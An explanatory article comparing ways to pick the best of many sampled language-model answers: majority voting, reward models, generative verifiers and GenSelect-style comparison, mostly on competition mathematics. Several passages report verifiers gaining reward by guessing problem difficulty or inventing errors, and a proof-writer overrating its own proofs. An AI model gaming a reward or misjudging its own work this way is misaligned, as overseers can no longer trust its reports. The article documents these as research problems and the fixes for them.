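# Comparing candidate answers or scoring them one by one: GenSelect and generative reward models

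## The problem of choosing one answer from many

GenSelect and generative reward models both use a language model to judge which of several generated answers to the same problem is best. A generative reward model grades one solution at a time. GenSelect puts several solutions into a single prompt, and the model outputs the number of the one it judges best. Much of the evidence on how they compare comes from competition mathematics, where problems have short, known answers, so researchers can quickly check whether the chosen solution is correct.

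Developers need a judge because language models generate text partly at random. At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same problem can therefore end in different answers, and developers make use of this by running a model many times. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's system for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which reached the gold-medal threshold. The system started with 384 attempts at each problem but could submit only one proof for each.

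The more attempts a model makes at a problem, the more likely it is that at least one is correct. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition-style questions. The model reached the correct answer at least once on 82.9% of the problems with 100 samples each, and on 98.44% with 10,000. When a program can check every attempt, more sampling therefore solves more problems. In the same study, a coding model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250, because each issue came with tests that could identify a working fix. A mathematics question without an answer key usually has no such test, so a selection method has to choose among the attempts without knowing which are correct.

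### Terms, and an example with eight samples

Each solution that a model samples for a problem is a candidate. Pass@1 is the share of problems that the model solves with a single candidate, which researchers usually estimate by averaging over many candidates. Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N candidates is correct, so it is the highest score that any method of picking from those N candidates can reach.

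Majority voting takes the final answer that most candidates reach and ignores the reasoning behind it. The technique goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which used up to 40 samples per question. Best-of-N samples N candidates and keeps the one that a selection method ranks highest. The model that chooses is called the selector, and it may also have written the candidates.

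Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 113 and a model produces eight candidates. Four make the same mistake and end in 97, two end in 113, one in 120 and one in 64. A candidate picked at random has a 25% chance of being right. Pass@8 counts the problem as solved because at least one candidate is correct. Majority voting returns 97, which is wrong. (In this literature, "majority" means the most common answer, even if it isn't more than half.) A selector that reads the solutions could still return 113 if it detects the mistake the four share.

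The same eight candidates also give an estimate for smaller samples. If c of N candidates are correct, the chance that k of them, drawn without replacement, include a correct one is

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With N = 8, c = 2 and k = 4 this gives 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. Brown and colleagues average this quantity over all problems to get their figures.

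Drawing more samples would not correct the vote in this example. If the model reaches 97 half the time and 113 a quarter of the time, a thousand samples will almost certainly include a correct solution, but the vote will almost certainly return 97. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove more generally in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, as N grows, the accuracy of majority voting converges to the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. They tested a small Llama model with 256 samples for each of 500 MATH problems. The correct answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems, but the accuracy of the vote levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples.

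Voting is still a better method than the example suggests. In the same data, more than half of the samples were correct for only 20% of the problems. Voting did more than twice as well as that because wrong answers tend to scatter, so a correct answer can win with well under half the votes. Voting fails when the wrong answers agree with each other. A selector that looks at the content of the solutions doesn't have this limitation, but it is limited by how well it can tell right from wrong. The methods that Brown and colleagues tried showed little of this skill. When they went from 100 to 10,000 samples, the largest improvement they saw from either voting or a reward model was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

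### How large the gap is

*GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba with downloadable weights, on the 256 problems in Comp-Math-24-25. A single sample solved 60.0% of the problems on average. A majority vote over 64 samples solved 68.4% (175 problems), and a perfect choice among the 64 would have solved 85.2% (218 problems). A better selector could therefore solve up to 43 more problems than majority voting.

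One way to measure a selector's success is by the share of this room that it uses. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) defines this share as the selector's gain in accuracy over majority voting, divided by the difference between pass@N and majority-voting accuracy. On the QwQ-32B figures, a selector with 76.8% accuracy would score one half. A selector less accurate than majority voting would have a negative score.

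Comp-Math-24-25 combines problems from two American competitions for school students. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) supplies 60 problems, 30 each from 2024 and 2025. The other 196 are from three rounds of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), held in February 2024, November 2024 and February 2025. The set first appeared in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA report on a competition entry. The team used only recent problems to reduce the risk that models had seen them in training. They left out proofs and questions with partial credit because neither can be graded by checking for an exact match with the known answer.

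Comp-Math-24-25 pools problems to make scores less noisy. Many papers report results on AIME alone, which has only 30 questions. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, its score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points on 30 problems and about 3 on 256. The difference between two selectors varies less by chance than this when both work on the same candidates, because they face the same easy and hard problems. Even so, a difference of one percentage point on Comp-Math-24-25 is only two or three problems.

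The gap appears in other models too, though its size varies a good deal. The table adds the small Llama model from Bay and Yearick's data and two Qwen3 models that Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) tested in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, a follow-up to the GenSelect paper.

| Model and test set | Candidates per problem | One sample (%) | Majority vote (%) | Perfect choice (%) |
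|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, Comp-Math-24-25 | 64 | 60.0 | 68.4 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HMMT 2025 | 8 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, HMMT 2025 | 8 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 8 | 69.2 | 76.7 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 256 | 27 | 45 | 88 |

For the smallest Qwen3 model on HMMT, voting was no more accurate than a single sample, although the candidates included a correct answer for more than half the problems. For the 8-billion-parameter model on the same competition, voting scored less than seven points below a perfect choice among the candidates.

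QwQ-32B is an old model by now, and selection can no longer improve the best newer models' scores on the easier half of this material. LLM Stats' *AIME 2025 Leaderboard* lists several models at 100%. Selection still matters on harder problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that GPT-5 solved somewhat over two thirds of a harder band of olympiad problems, but solved every one at least once in four samples. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of a 50-problem contest, reports a best score of 42 by majority vote over eight samples, while the organisers' analysis put pass@20 for the model gpt-oss-120b at about 45.5. Some of that difference comes from using 20 samples instead of eight. The paper attributes the rest to "selection loss", meaning correct answers that were in the pool but lost the vote.

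### Reward models that output a number

The older alternative to voting is to train a second model to grade solutions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), researchers at OpenAI sampled 100 solutions to each test problem, used a trained verifier to estimate the probability that each was correct, and returned the one with the highest estimate. This kind of verifier is a discriminative reward model, which takes in a problem and one solution and outputs only a number, without an explanation.

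Training works as it does for any binary classifier. Developers collect solutions, label each one correct or incorrect, and adjust a language model so that its score r, a number between 0 and 1, is high for correct solutions and low for incorrect ones. The penalty is −log r for a correct solution and −log(1 − r) for an incorrect one, so a confident error receives the largest penalty. The OpenAI team's labels depended only on the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning counted as correct.

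Scores can also be used in weighted majority voting, where each candidate adds its score, rather than one full vote, to its answer's total. If the two solutions ending in 113 in the example above each scored 0.9 and the four ending in 97 each scored 0.3, then 113 would win by 1.8 to 1.2. Toshniwal and colleagues found in the GenSelect experiments that weighted voting worked better than taking the top-scoring solution.

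A reward model that outputs only a number has no room to work through a solution before grading it. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix at $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each with a 20% discount for the pair. The candidate solution overlooks the word "each", prices the pair at $8 instead of $16, and concludes that Tim saves $42 instead of $34. A discriminative reward model gave this solution a score of 0.999.

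A single example shows only that such failures happen. On Comp-Math-24-25, a strong discriminative model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, reached 66.8% on the same QwQ-32B candidates for which plain voting reached 68.4%. The gap is four problems, too few to show that the reward model was worse than voting, but the 72-billion-parameter model brought no visible benefit. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the solutions it was trained on and those it had to grade. They also cite earlier findings that discriminative models do worse relative to voting as the number of candidates grows.

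### Judging in words

Besides outputting a number, a language model can write out a line-by-line check of a solution and then give a verdict. In pointwise judgement, the model judges each candidate alone, and the probability it assigns to the word "Yes" can serve as the candidate's score. It can also read two or more candidates together and name the best, which is called pairwise judgement with two candidates and N-way judgement with more.

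GenSelect, the N-way version, grew out of the second progress prize of the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO-2), a competition on the data science platform Kaggle that drew over 2,200 teams. Each entry had five hours on four NVIDIA L4 graphics processors to solve 50 unpublished problems at national olympiad level. NVIDIA's team won with 34 correct answers, choosing its answers by voting. According to NVIDIA's blog post *Math Test?*, the system might attempt a problem 12 times and take the most common answer, stopping early once four or more attempts agreed.

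The team knew that voting left correct answers unused. On Comp-Math-24-25, a practice set they had assembled for the contest, their merged 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.1% by a vote over 16 samples but had a pass@16 of 81.3%. To close this gap, they built 566,000 training examples in which a model reads several solution summaries and picks a correct one. They left the method out of their winning entry because of the competition's strict time limits. Moshkov and colleagues still report that, in early experiments, comparing several solutions gave significantly better results than judging each one separately. Three months later, the GenSelect paper tested this directly by prompting existing reasoning models, with no special training.

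The name GenRM, for generative reward model, refers to two different methods. Zhang and colleagues use it for a pointwise method, which takes one solution and outputs the probability of "Yes". In the same year, *Generative Reward Models* by Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) used it for a model that takes two responses and indicates which is preferable. That model was trained on pairs of responses with a recorded preference, many of them replies to everyday requests where correctness is not the main issue. The two methods are easy to confuse, and the AIMO-2 report itself credits the Yes/No method to Mahan and colleagues. It is safest to keep the plain name GenRM for the pointwise method and to call the other a pairwise GenRM. A claim that comparison beats "GenRM" makes sense only for the pointwise method, since a pairwise GenRM already compares responses.

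## Scoring each solution alone: how generative reward models work

A pointwise GenRM reduces judging to a question that a language model can answer in one word. Zhang and colleagues show the model a problem x and a candidate solution y, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", abbreviated here as I. The candidate's score is the probability of "Yes" as the next token:

score(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, I).

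The probability of "Yes" is more informative than the word alone. If one candidate gets "Yes" with probability 0.97 and another with 0.58, both verdicts are "Yes", but Best-of-N can still select the first.

### Writing out the check first

The direct version has to answer at once, like a discriminative reward model. A second version, GenRM-CoT (for "chain of thought"), begins with the instruction "Let's verify step by step", abbreviated here as J. The model writes a check v of the solution and only then answers the question:

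score(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, J, v, I).

Because the model samples the check at random, a second check of the same solution can take a different route and end in a different verdict. The third formula evens this out by averaging over K separate checks, v₁ to v_K:

score(x, y) = (1/K) × [p(Yes | x, y, J, v₁, I) + … + p(Yes | x, y, J, v_K, I)].

Zhang and colleagues call this step majority voting, although it averages probabilities and doesn't count votes. They used K = 32 by default.

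With K = 4, one of the eight candidates from the earlier example, a correct solution ending in 113, gets "Yes" probabilities of 0.97, 0.92, 0.08 and 0.95. The third is low because that check wrongly reports a mistake. The solution's score is (0.97 + 0.92 + 0.08 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.73. Another candidate, a wrong solution ending in 97, gets 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 and 0.12, because the second check missed the error, and its score is 0.28. The averages correctly rank the first solution higher. With only one check each, drawn at random from these, the wrong solution would score higher in 3 of the 16 possible pairings.

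On the problem about Tim's streaming services, GenRM-CoT detected that the solution had overlooked the word "each" and gave it an average score of 0.0015, while the discriminative model gave it 0.999. It caught other errors by smaller margins. One solution to a MATH problem simplified −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 and got a constant term of −23/2 instead of −13. GenRM-CoT scored it 0.438 and the discriminative model scored it 0.827. A check can contain errors and still reach the right verdict. In one published example, the verifier marked a correct addition as wrong, recomputed it, got the same total, and then found the real mistake in the next step.

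### How the verifier learns

The main training data came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro generated 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 problems. The team kept at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions per problem and trained small Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on an even mix of the two.

The direct version is trained to predict a single word, Yes or No. The penalty is −log p(Yes) for a correct solution and −log p(No) for an incorrect one. This is almost the same as a discriminative reward model's penalty, and the two methods performed about equally well, though the direct GenRM did slightly better on some tasks. Most of the improvement in the paper therefore comes from the written checks.

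For GenRM-CoT, the penalty adds up −log p over every token of the check and the verdict, so the team needed many written checks to train on. A simple way to get them is to have a model check solutions and keep the checks whose verdict matches the known label. But a model that guesses is right half the time, so many checks with bad reasoning pass this filter. Zhang and colleagues got better checks by also showing Gemini a reference solution, meaning another solution to the same problem that reached the correct answer, so that Gemini could look for the step where the candidate went wrong. A model wrote the reference solutions too, so the method needed neither human experts nor a stronger model.

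The team still discarded checks with the wrong verdict. They also used a solution's checks only if more than half of them agreed with the automatic answer-checker, because some solutions reach the right number by faulty reasoning. They trained the verifier itself without the reference solution, since it won't have one at test time. It still learns the format, writing its own version of a step under lines headed "Expected Answer".

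The last ingredient is practice at solving problems. The full training loss is

loss = (loss on checks and verdicts) + λ × (loss on writing correct solutions),

where λ sets the weight of the solution-writing examples. The team used λ = 1/4 for GSM8K. Adding these examples made the verifiers more accurate on every task, but too many of them made the verifiers worse. The benefit also ran the other way, since models that had practised checking produced a correct solution for more of the problems.

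### The 2024 results

On GSM8K, Gemini 1.0 Pro answered 73% of the problems correctly with a single solution, and using GenRM-CoT to choose among 16 solutions raised this to 93.4%. On MATH, choosing among 32 solutions raised accuracy from 28% to 44.6%, although the verifier had been trained only on the much easier GSM8K problems. Current models solve nearly all of both sets without a verifier, so these figures are now useful mainly for comparing methods.

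Both starting figures are for a single sample, and voting over the same candidates would have produced part of the gain. But GenRM-CoT also beat plain voting on MATH, and it needed 6.4 times fewer candidates to match the discriminative model's result with 32. Its lead over the discriminative model was smaller on a set of college mathematics questions, 56.1% to 53.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro, with no special training, to check each solution 32 times. It chose solutions less accurately than the weaker Gemma models they had trained as judges.

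### The untrained version that GenSelect was tested against

The GenSelect experiments use this untrained kind of GenRM. No earlier team had released a trained one, so Toshniwal and colleagues prompted QwQ-32B to check the solutions. This also let them use the same model as the judge in both methods.

The prompt contains one problem and one solution. QwQ-32B must check the calculations, then the logic from step to step, and then completeness, including edge cases. It must end its reply with "Yes" if the solution is "mathematically sound and correct", and otherwise with "No". The model reasons at length before it answers. The team sampled several checks per solution at a temperature of 0.6 (temperature controls how random the sampling is), but their description of the method doesn't include the exact number. The solutions were summaries of the original reasoning, as in GenSelect.

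The experiment fairly compares two ways of prompting one model, but it can't show whether GenSelect would beat a verifier trained for the purpose. The 2024 result for Gemini is weak evidence on this question because QwQ-32B had already learned to reason at length and Gemini 1.0 Pro had not. More informative work from 2025 on reasoning models found that training still made a large difference.

### Reinforcement learning since 2025

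Zhang and colleagues taught their verifier to imitate written checks. With reinforcement learning, the model writes its own checks, receives a reward if its verdict is right, and becomes more likely to write checks like those that earned rewards. Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, trained a reasoning model this way at ByteDance. The reward was +1 if the verdict matched the solution's label and −1 if it didn't. They labeled each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one.

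If the sampled solutions to a training problem are all correct or all wrong, the verifier can earn the reward by recognising how hard the problem is, without finding any mistake. Shi and Jin removed such problems, and accuracy rose more than it did without the filter. A verifier that had learned only to recognise difficulty would not help choose a solution, because all the candidates answer the same problem.

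Training raised Heimdall's share of correct verdicts on solutions to AIME 2024 problems from 62.5% to 94.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model without this training, reached 80.9%. With a majority vote over many verdicts per solution, Heimdall's accuracy was about 97.5% on AIME 2024 and 96.0% on AIME 2025. AIME 2025 is the cleaner test because the team had used AIME 2024 to choose which version of the model to keep. Solutions to hard problems weren't always the hardest to judge. On one problem that the solver got right 67% of the time, Heimdall misjudged 17 of the 64 solutions.

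To choose an answer, Shi and Jin combined the verdicts with the number of candidates behind each answer. With N candidates and M checks of each, they pick the answer a with the highest value of

r(a) − α × ln(NM) / (N_a M + 1),

where r(a) is the share of "correct" verdicts among all checks of solutions ending in a, N_a is the number of those solutions, and α is a constant, which they set to 0.1. The second term is a penalty for thin evidence. In the example with eight candidates, suppose each gets one check, both solutions ending in 113 pass, and so does the only one ending in 120. Without the penalty, the two answers tie at 1. The penalty is 0.07 for 113 and 0.10 for 120, so 113 wins. With more checks the penalty shrinks and the verdicts decide almost everything.

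The team tried this on AIME 2025 with solutions from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that solved 54.2% of the problems with one sample. Majority voting levelled off at 70%. With 256 candidates and 64 checks of each, the verifier reached 83.3%, which is four more of the 30 problems than majority voting, but it needed over 16,000 checks per problem. Picking a correct candidate whenever there was one would have reached 93.3%. On four problems only one of the 256 candidates was correct, and the verifier found it for one of them. The other three needed spatial reasoning, which Shi and Jin describe as a weakness of the underlying model.

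*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) extends this method by having a model judge its own solutions, again with a reward for matching the label. Proofs have no final answer to compare, so they can't be labelled this way. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore had mathematicians grade proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omitted details) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). If the expert's grade is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, so a verifier that gives 0.5 to a perfect proof receives half the reward.

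A verifier can earn this reward in full by giving a flawed proof the right grade, even if it describes errors that don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge, a "meta-verifier", to assess whether the reported errors are real and whether they justify the grade, and multiplied the reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grades stayed the same. This suggests that grades alone are a poor measure of whether a verifier found the actual mistakes.

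The team also found that when a model wrote and assessed a proof in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. So they rewarded honest self-assessment when training the proof-writer. For the hardest contest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the proofs with the highest average grades, for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

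A more recent verifier, from *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), also trains with a meta-verifier, but combines its checks more strictly. It checks a proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight checks do. The paper calls this "pessimistic verification", which is also Shi and Jin's name for their quite different formula. Unanimity works well against flaws that are easy to miss. If each check independently had a 50% chance of missing a flaw, all eight would miss it only 0.4% of the time. It also costs some good proofs: if each check accepted a correct proof 95% of the time, all eight would accept it only 66% of the time. The complete procedure had an F1 score of 82.1, well above that of GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. (F1 combines the share of accepted proofs that are correct with the share of correct proofs that the judge accepts.)

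### How much the prompt matters

Only the prompt determines how strict an untrained judge is. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) measured the prompt's effect in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, using 19 hard short-answer problems they call Challenge-19. For each problem, they generated equal numbers of solutions with correct and incorrect final answers. A model judged each solution five times, and they took the majority verdict.

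They compared three prompts from earlier work. The General Summary prompt tells the model to review each step and give a verdict. The OPC prompt, from the Open Proof Corpus of human-graded proofs, tells it to accept work that would earn at least five of seven points. The GIMO prompt, adapted from a system for olympiad problems, tells it to accept a solution "only if every step is rigorously justified".

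| Judge | Prompt | Correct solutions accepted (%) | Accepted solutions that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | General Summary | 52.7 | 86.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OPC | 50.3 | 86.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GIMO | 2.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | General Summary | 74.9 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | OPC | 67.4 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | GIMO | 15.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-30B after training | OPC | 17.2 | 62.6 |
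| Qwen3-30B after training | GIMO | 22.7 | 66.3 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, accepted about half of the correct solutions under the OPC prompt and 2% under the GIMO prompt. The prompt's grading standard seems to matter more than its exact wording. The model accepted 1.8% and 2.9% under two variants of the GIMO prompt, and between 33% and 49% under five other prompts.

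"Correct" in the table refers only to the final answer. Some of the rejected solutions probably had real gaps in their reasoning, and the judge is supposed to reject those under the GIMO prompt, so the 2% figure partly reflects the prompt's strictness. But because the judge rejects nearly everything, a developer would learn almost nothing from it about whether an answer is right.

The right-hand column better shows whether a judge can tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Half the solutions are correct, so a judge that accepted solutions at random would score 50%. Under the OPC prompt, GPT-OSS-120B accepted about 8% of the wrong solutions, while Qwen3-30B, a smaller model from Alibaba, accepted about 44%. The smaller model also accepted more of the correct solutions, mainly because it accepted more solutions overall.

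Mahdavi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B on human-graded proofs from the Open Proof Corpus (OPC). Training nearly closed the wide gap between the two prompts, mostly because the model became strict under the OPC prompt too. For these problems, the share of accepted solutions that were correct rose by about two points, which is within the noise. On a separate set of contest proofs, that share rose from 23% to 54% under the OPC prompt. The researchers suspect that the model learned to notice missing justifications and to be stricter in general, without becoming better at mathematics.

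Shi and Jin had seen a much larger gain on short-answer problems. They labeled solutions by their final answers and prompted the verifier to judge only whether the final answer was correct. The comparison isn't exact, because the models and problems also differ, but each verifier may have simply improved at what its labels rewarded.

### Verdicts need a threshold, and rankings don't

A judge that is too strict or too lenient gives bad verdicts but can still select well. Suppose a correct candidate passes 90% of its checks under a lenient prompt and a wrong one passes 60%, while under a strict prompt they pass 20% and 5%. If a candidate must pass at least half its checks to be accepted, the judge accepts both under the lenient prompt and rejects both under the strict one. Best-of-N picks the correct candidate in both cases because it has the higher score. Any change to the scores that preserves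 their order leaves the top candidate the same.

For this reason Zhang and colleagues reported the accuracy of verdicts separately from Best-of-N results. Mahdavi and colleagues found that one can improve without the other. They had GPT-OSS-120B write several judgements of each solution and then choose the most convincing judgement. On Challenge-19, this raised the share of accepted solutions that were correct from 86.2% to 90.1%. The same technique brought no improvement when they used it to select the best of several proofs.

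Strictness can still damage a ranking in two ways. The first is that a correct solution can get a "No" on every sampled check, which leaves it level with the wrong solutions. If a correct solution has only a 5% chance of passing each check, this happens 77% of the time with five checks and 19% of the time with 32. A score based on the probability of "Yes" is less affected by this than a count of verdicts.

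The second affects weighted majority voting, which depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. In the earlier example, the two solutions ending in 113 scored 0.9 each and the four ending in 97 scored 0.3 each, so 113 won. A more lenient judge might give 0.95 and 0.7. The order is unchanged, but 97 now wins by a total of 2.8 to 1.9.

### The pairwise GenRM

The pairwise GenRM of Mahan and colleagues takes a prompt and two responses, labelled A and B, and outputs the letter of the better one. Like the pointwise GenRM, it comes in two versions. One outputs the letter immediately, and the probabilities of the two letters show how strong the preference is. The other writes out a comparison before giving the letter. The instructions list criteria including helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail.

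The first version learns to output the letter of the response that the dataset marks as preferred. The second version trains on comparisons it writes itself, and in the most successful variant it learns to favour those that end in the right letter over those that end in the wrong one. Mahan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way on pairs of answers to reasoning tasks. On new pairs from the same collection, it was right 90.2% of the time, compared with about 94% for conventional reward models. On reasoning questions from a different benchmark, it was right 87.2% of the time, while a conventional model trained on the same data did worse than chance.

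Reinforcement learning has since improved pairwise judges as well. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used it to train a 4-billion-parameter model to compare short stories, which raised its agreement with a larger judge model from 60.0% to 83.2%. Judges that answered immediately were less accurate on the test pairs than judges that reasoned first, but training with them usually produced better story-writing models.

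Some pairwise judges also report how much better one response is. One version of the judge in *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) outputs a whole number from −3 to 3, excluding 0. The sign shows which response is better, and the size shows by how much. The number compares the two responses but gives neither a score of its own. Hong and colleagues note that such judges are therefore poorly suited to standard reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for each response. The lack of individual scores also causes problems for best-of-N. Picking one of eight candidates takes at least seven pairwise comparisons, and the judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

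## Why comparing might be easier than scoring

A judge that only compares answers doesn't produce individual scores, as a pointwise judge does, so developers need a reason to expect it to choose better. Researchers have suggested four reasons. Scores may lack a common scale, and they may bunch together at the top. The differences between two solutions may show a judge where to look for mistakes, and a comparison may contain less random error than a pair of scores.

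### Two models of comparison

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of comparison in 1927. Every item has a hidden quality w. A judge who compares items i and j perceives the difference in quality plus a random error, and picks i if the total is positive. If the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, then

P(i beats j) = Φ((w_i − w_j) / τ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, uses a logistic curve instead:

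P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_i − w_j) / s)),

where s plays the same role as τ. With s = 1, an item wins 50% of the time against an equal, 73% of the time against an item one unit worse, and 88% of the time against an item two units worse.

Statisticians usually apply these models in reverse, by collecting many comparisons and finding the qualities that make the observed wins and losses most likely. This gives every item a number, even if many pairs were never compared.

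However, the qualities have no fixed zero point. Adding 100 to every quality leaves all the differences, and so all the probabilities, unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show that one solution is better than another, but not that either is correct. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, fix the zero point by requiring the qualities to sum to zero.

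### Do scores need a common scale?

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for comparison in *V1* because hidden qualities in models like Bradley-Terry have no absolute scale. They say a judge that sees one solution alone has nothing to measure it against, so its scores will vary a lot and will often be too high for solutions that are plausible but wrong. They call this "calibration collapse".

The mathematical premise doesn't support that conclusion. The missing zero limits only what comparisons reveal, so it doesn't apply to a judge who grades against an outside standard. Competition mathematics has such a standard, because an answer of 113 is right or wrong regardless of the other candidates. The probability of "Yes" also has a definite meaning. If a judge is well calibrated, about 80% of the solutions that score 0.8 are correct, and researchers can check this on problems with known answers.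 Singh and colleagues' own prompt for mathematics defines a score of 10 as "certainly correct" and 5 as uncertain. The argument is stronger for short stories or essays, which have no answer key.

Judges may still be too generous in practice, but leniency that is the same for every candidate doesn't change their ranking, as the example with lenient and strict prompts showed. It does matter when scores from different problems go into one ranking, or when a developer uses a score to decide whether to give an answer at all.

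In school examinations, unlike in Best-of-N, different examiners mark different scripts. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, studied 150 English essays that 17 examiners had each marked. They measured how well the marks matched the students' results in other English assessments. A single examiner's mark had a correlation of 0.48 with coursework marks, while scores from comparisons reached 0.57. Rescaling the marks so that every examiner had the same average and spread raised the correlation for single marks to 0.51. When they used English literature results instead of coursework marks, rescaling closed about half the gap between single marks and comparisons. In Best-of-N, one model judges every candidate with the same prompt, so rescaling would correct little.

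Leniency doesn't cancel out when it varies between checks. One check may require a justification for every step while the next allows small gaps. If each candidate is checked separately, a wrong solution can win because its check was more lenient. In a comparison, both candidates are judged by the same reading of the problem and the same standard. The variation between checks is a form of noise, so averaging over several checks also reduces it.

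### Scores that pile up at the top

A judge can't use scores to choose between two candidates with the same score. Singh and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, rate its own solutions to programming problems from 1 to 10. On one problem, four of its 16 solutions were correct. The model gave 12 of the 16 the top score, but only three of those 12 were correct. Picking at random among the top-scored solutions would therefore have given a 25% chance of a correct one, the same as picking at random from all 16.

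The solution selected by score tried every element for every number. It gave the right output on small examples but was too slow for large inputs. When the same model compared solutions in pairs, it selected one with a much faster method.

In another problem, only one of the 16 solutions was correct. The model scored it 8 and gave a wrong solution 10, but the comparisons put the correct one first. Singh and colleagues also use this case to illustrate saturation, but the scores here were different and in the wrong order, which a finer scale would not have fixed.

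In two other cases, the result of scoring depended on the rule for breaking ties, which was to take the first solution in the list. On a problem with 14 correct solutions, 15 of the 16 scored 10, and the rule picked a wrong one. A random choice among the tied solutions would have been right 14 times out of 15. On the other problem, all 16 solutions scored 10, and scoring picked the only correct one just because it was listed first. Comparison chose a wrong solution there and ranked the correct one last. Singh and colleagues suggest that when solutions look alike, comparisons can turn small differences in style into a ranking.

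These cases were picked from 131 problems to illustrate how the two methods differ, so they don't show how often scores saturate. The setup also made ties likely, because each solution received a single rating on a ten-value scale. The comparison method used 48 comparisons for 16 solutions, so each solution took part in six on average. Averaging six separate ratings per solution would probably have broken many of the ties, and using the probability of "Yes" as the score might have too.

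With the comparison prompt, the model also rates each of the two solutions from 1 to 10, and the one with the higher rating wins. The experiments therefore test whether a model rates solutions better when both are in the same prompt. Two solutions can still tie, but the model could at least take their differences into account.

Ties at the top score matter less in short-answer mathematics than in programming. If all the tied candidates end in the correct answer, any of them will do, so ties cause errors only when wrong answers also get the top score.

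### Differences show where to look

Language models often miss a mistake when asked whether a solution contains one, but they are better at recognising it when told where it is. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) argue in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* that a second solution can show where the mistake is. Suppose one candidate ends in 97 and another in 113, and their working agrees until the fifth line, where the first counts a case twice. At least one of them must be wrong, and a judge that reads both can concentrate on the fifth line, whereas one that reads only the first solution has to check every line.

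Singh and colleagues give an example from software repair, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Two proposed fixes added the same condition to a program, but one didn't indent the next line, so the condition didn't control it. Gemini chose the broken fix when it scored the candidates separately and the working one when it compared them.

Zhao and colleagues built this idea into a selection procedure for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model wrote 200 candidates per problem, checked each one up to 50 times, and scored it by the share of checks it passed. If the three best scores were within 5% of one another and the answers disagreed, the model compared those candidates in pairs. In each comparison, it had to find the points where the two solutions diverged and decide which solution was correct at each point. It repeated every comparison 100 times, and the procedure selected the candidate that won the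 most pairings.

| Test set | Problems | Majority vote | Scores only | Scores, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 75 | 94 | 97 |
| AIME 2024, second exam | 15 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

On MATH, scoring alone solved three fewer problems than voting, but adding comparisons solved seven more than voting. The top three candidates had an average score of nearly 90%, so the scores did little to distinguish them. This result is consistent with both the saturation argument and the argument about locating errors.

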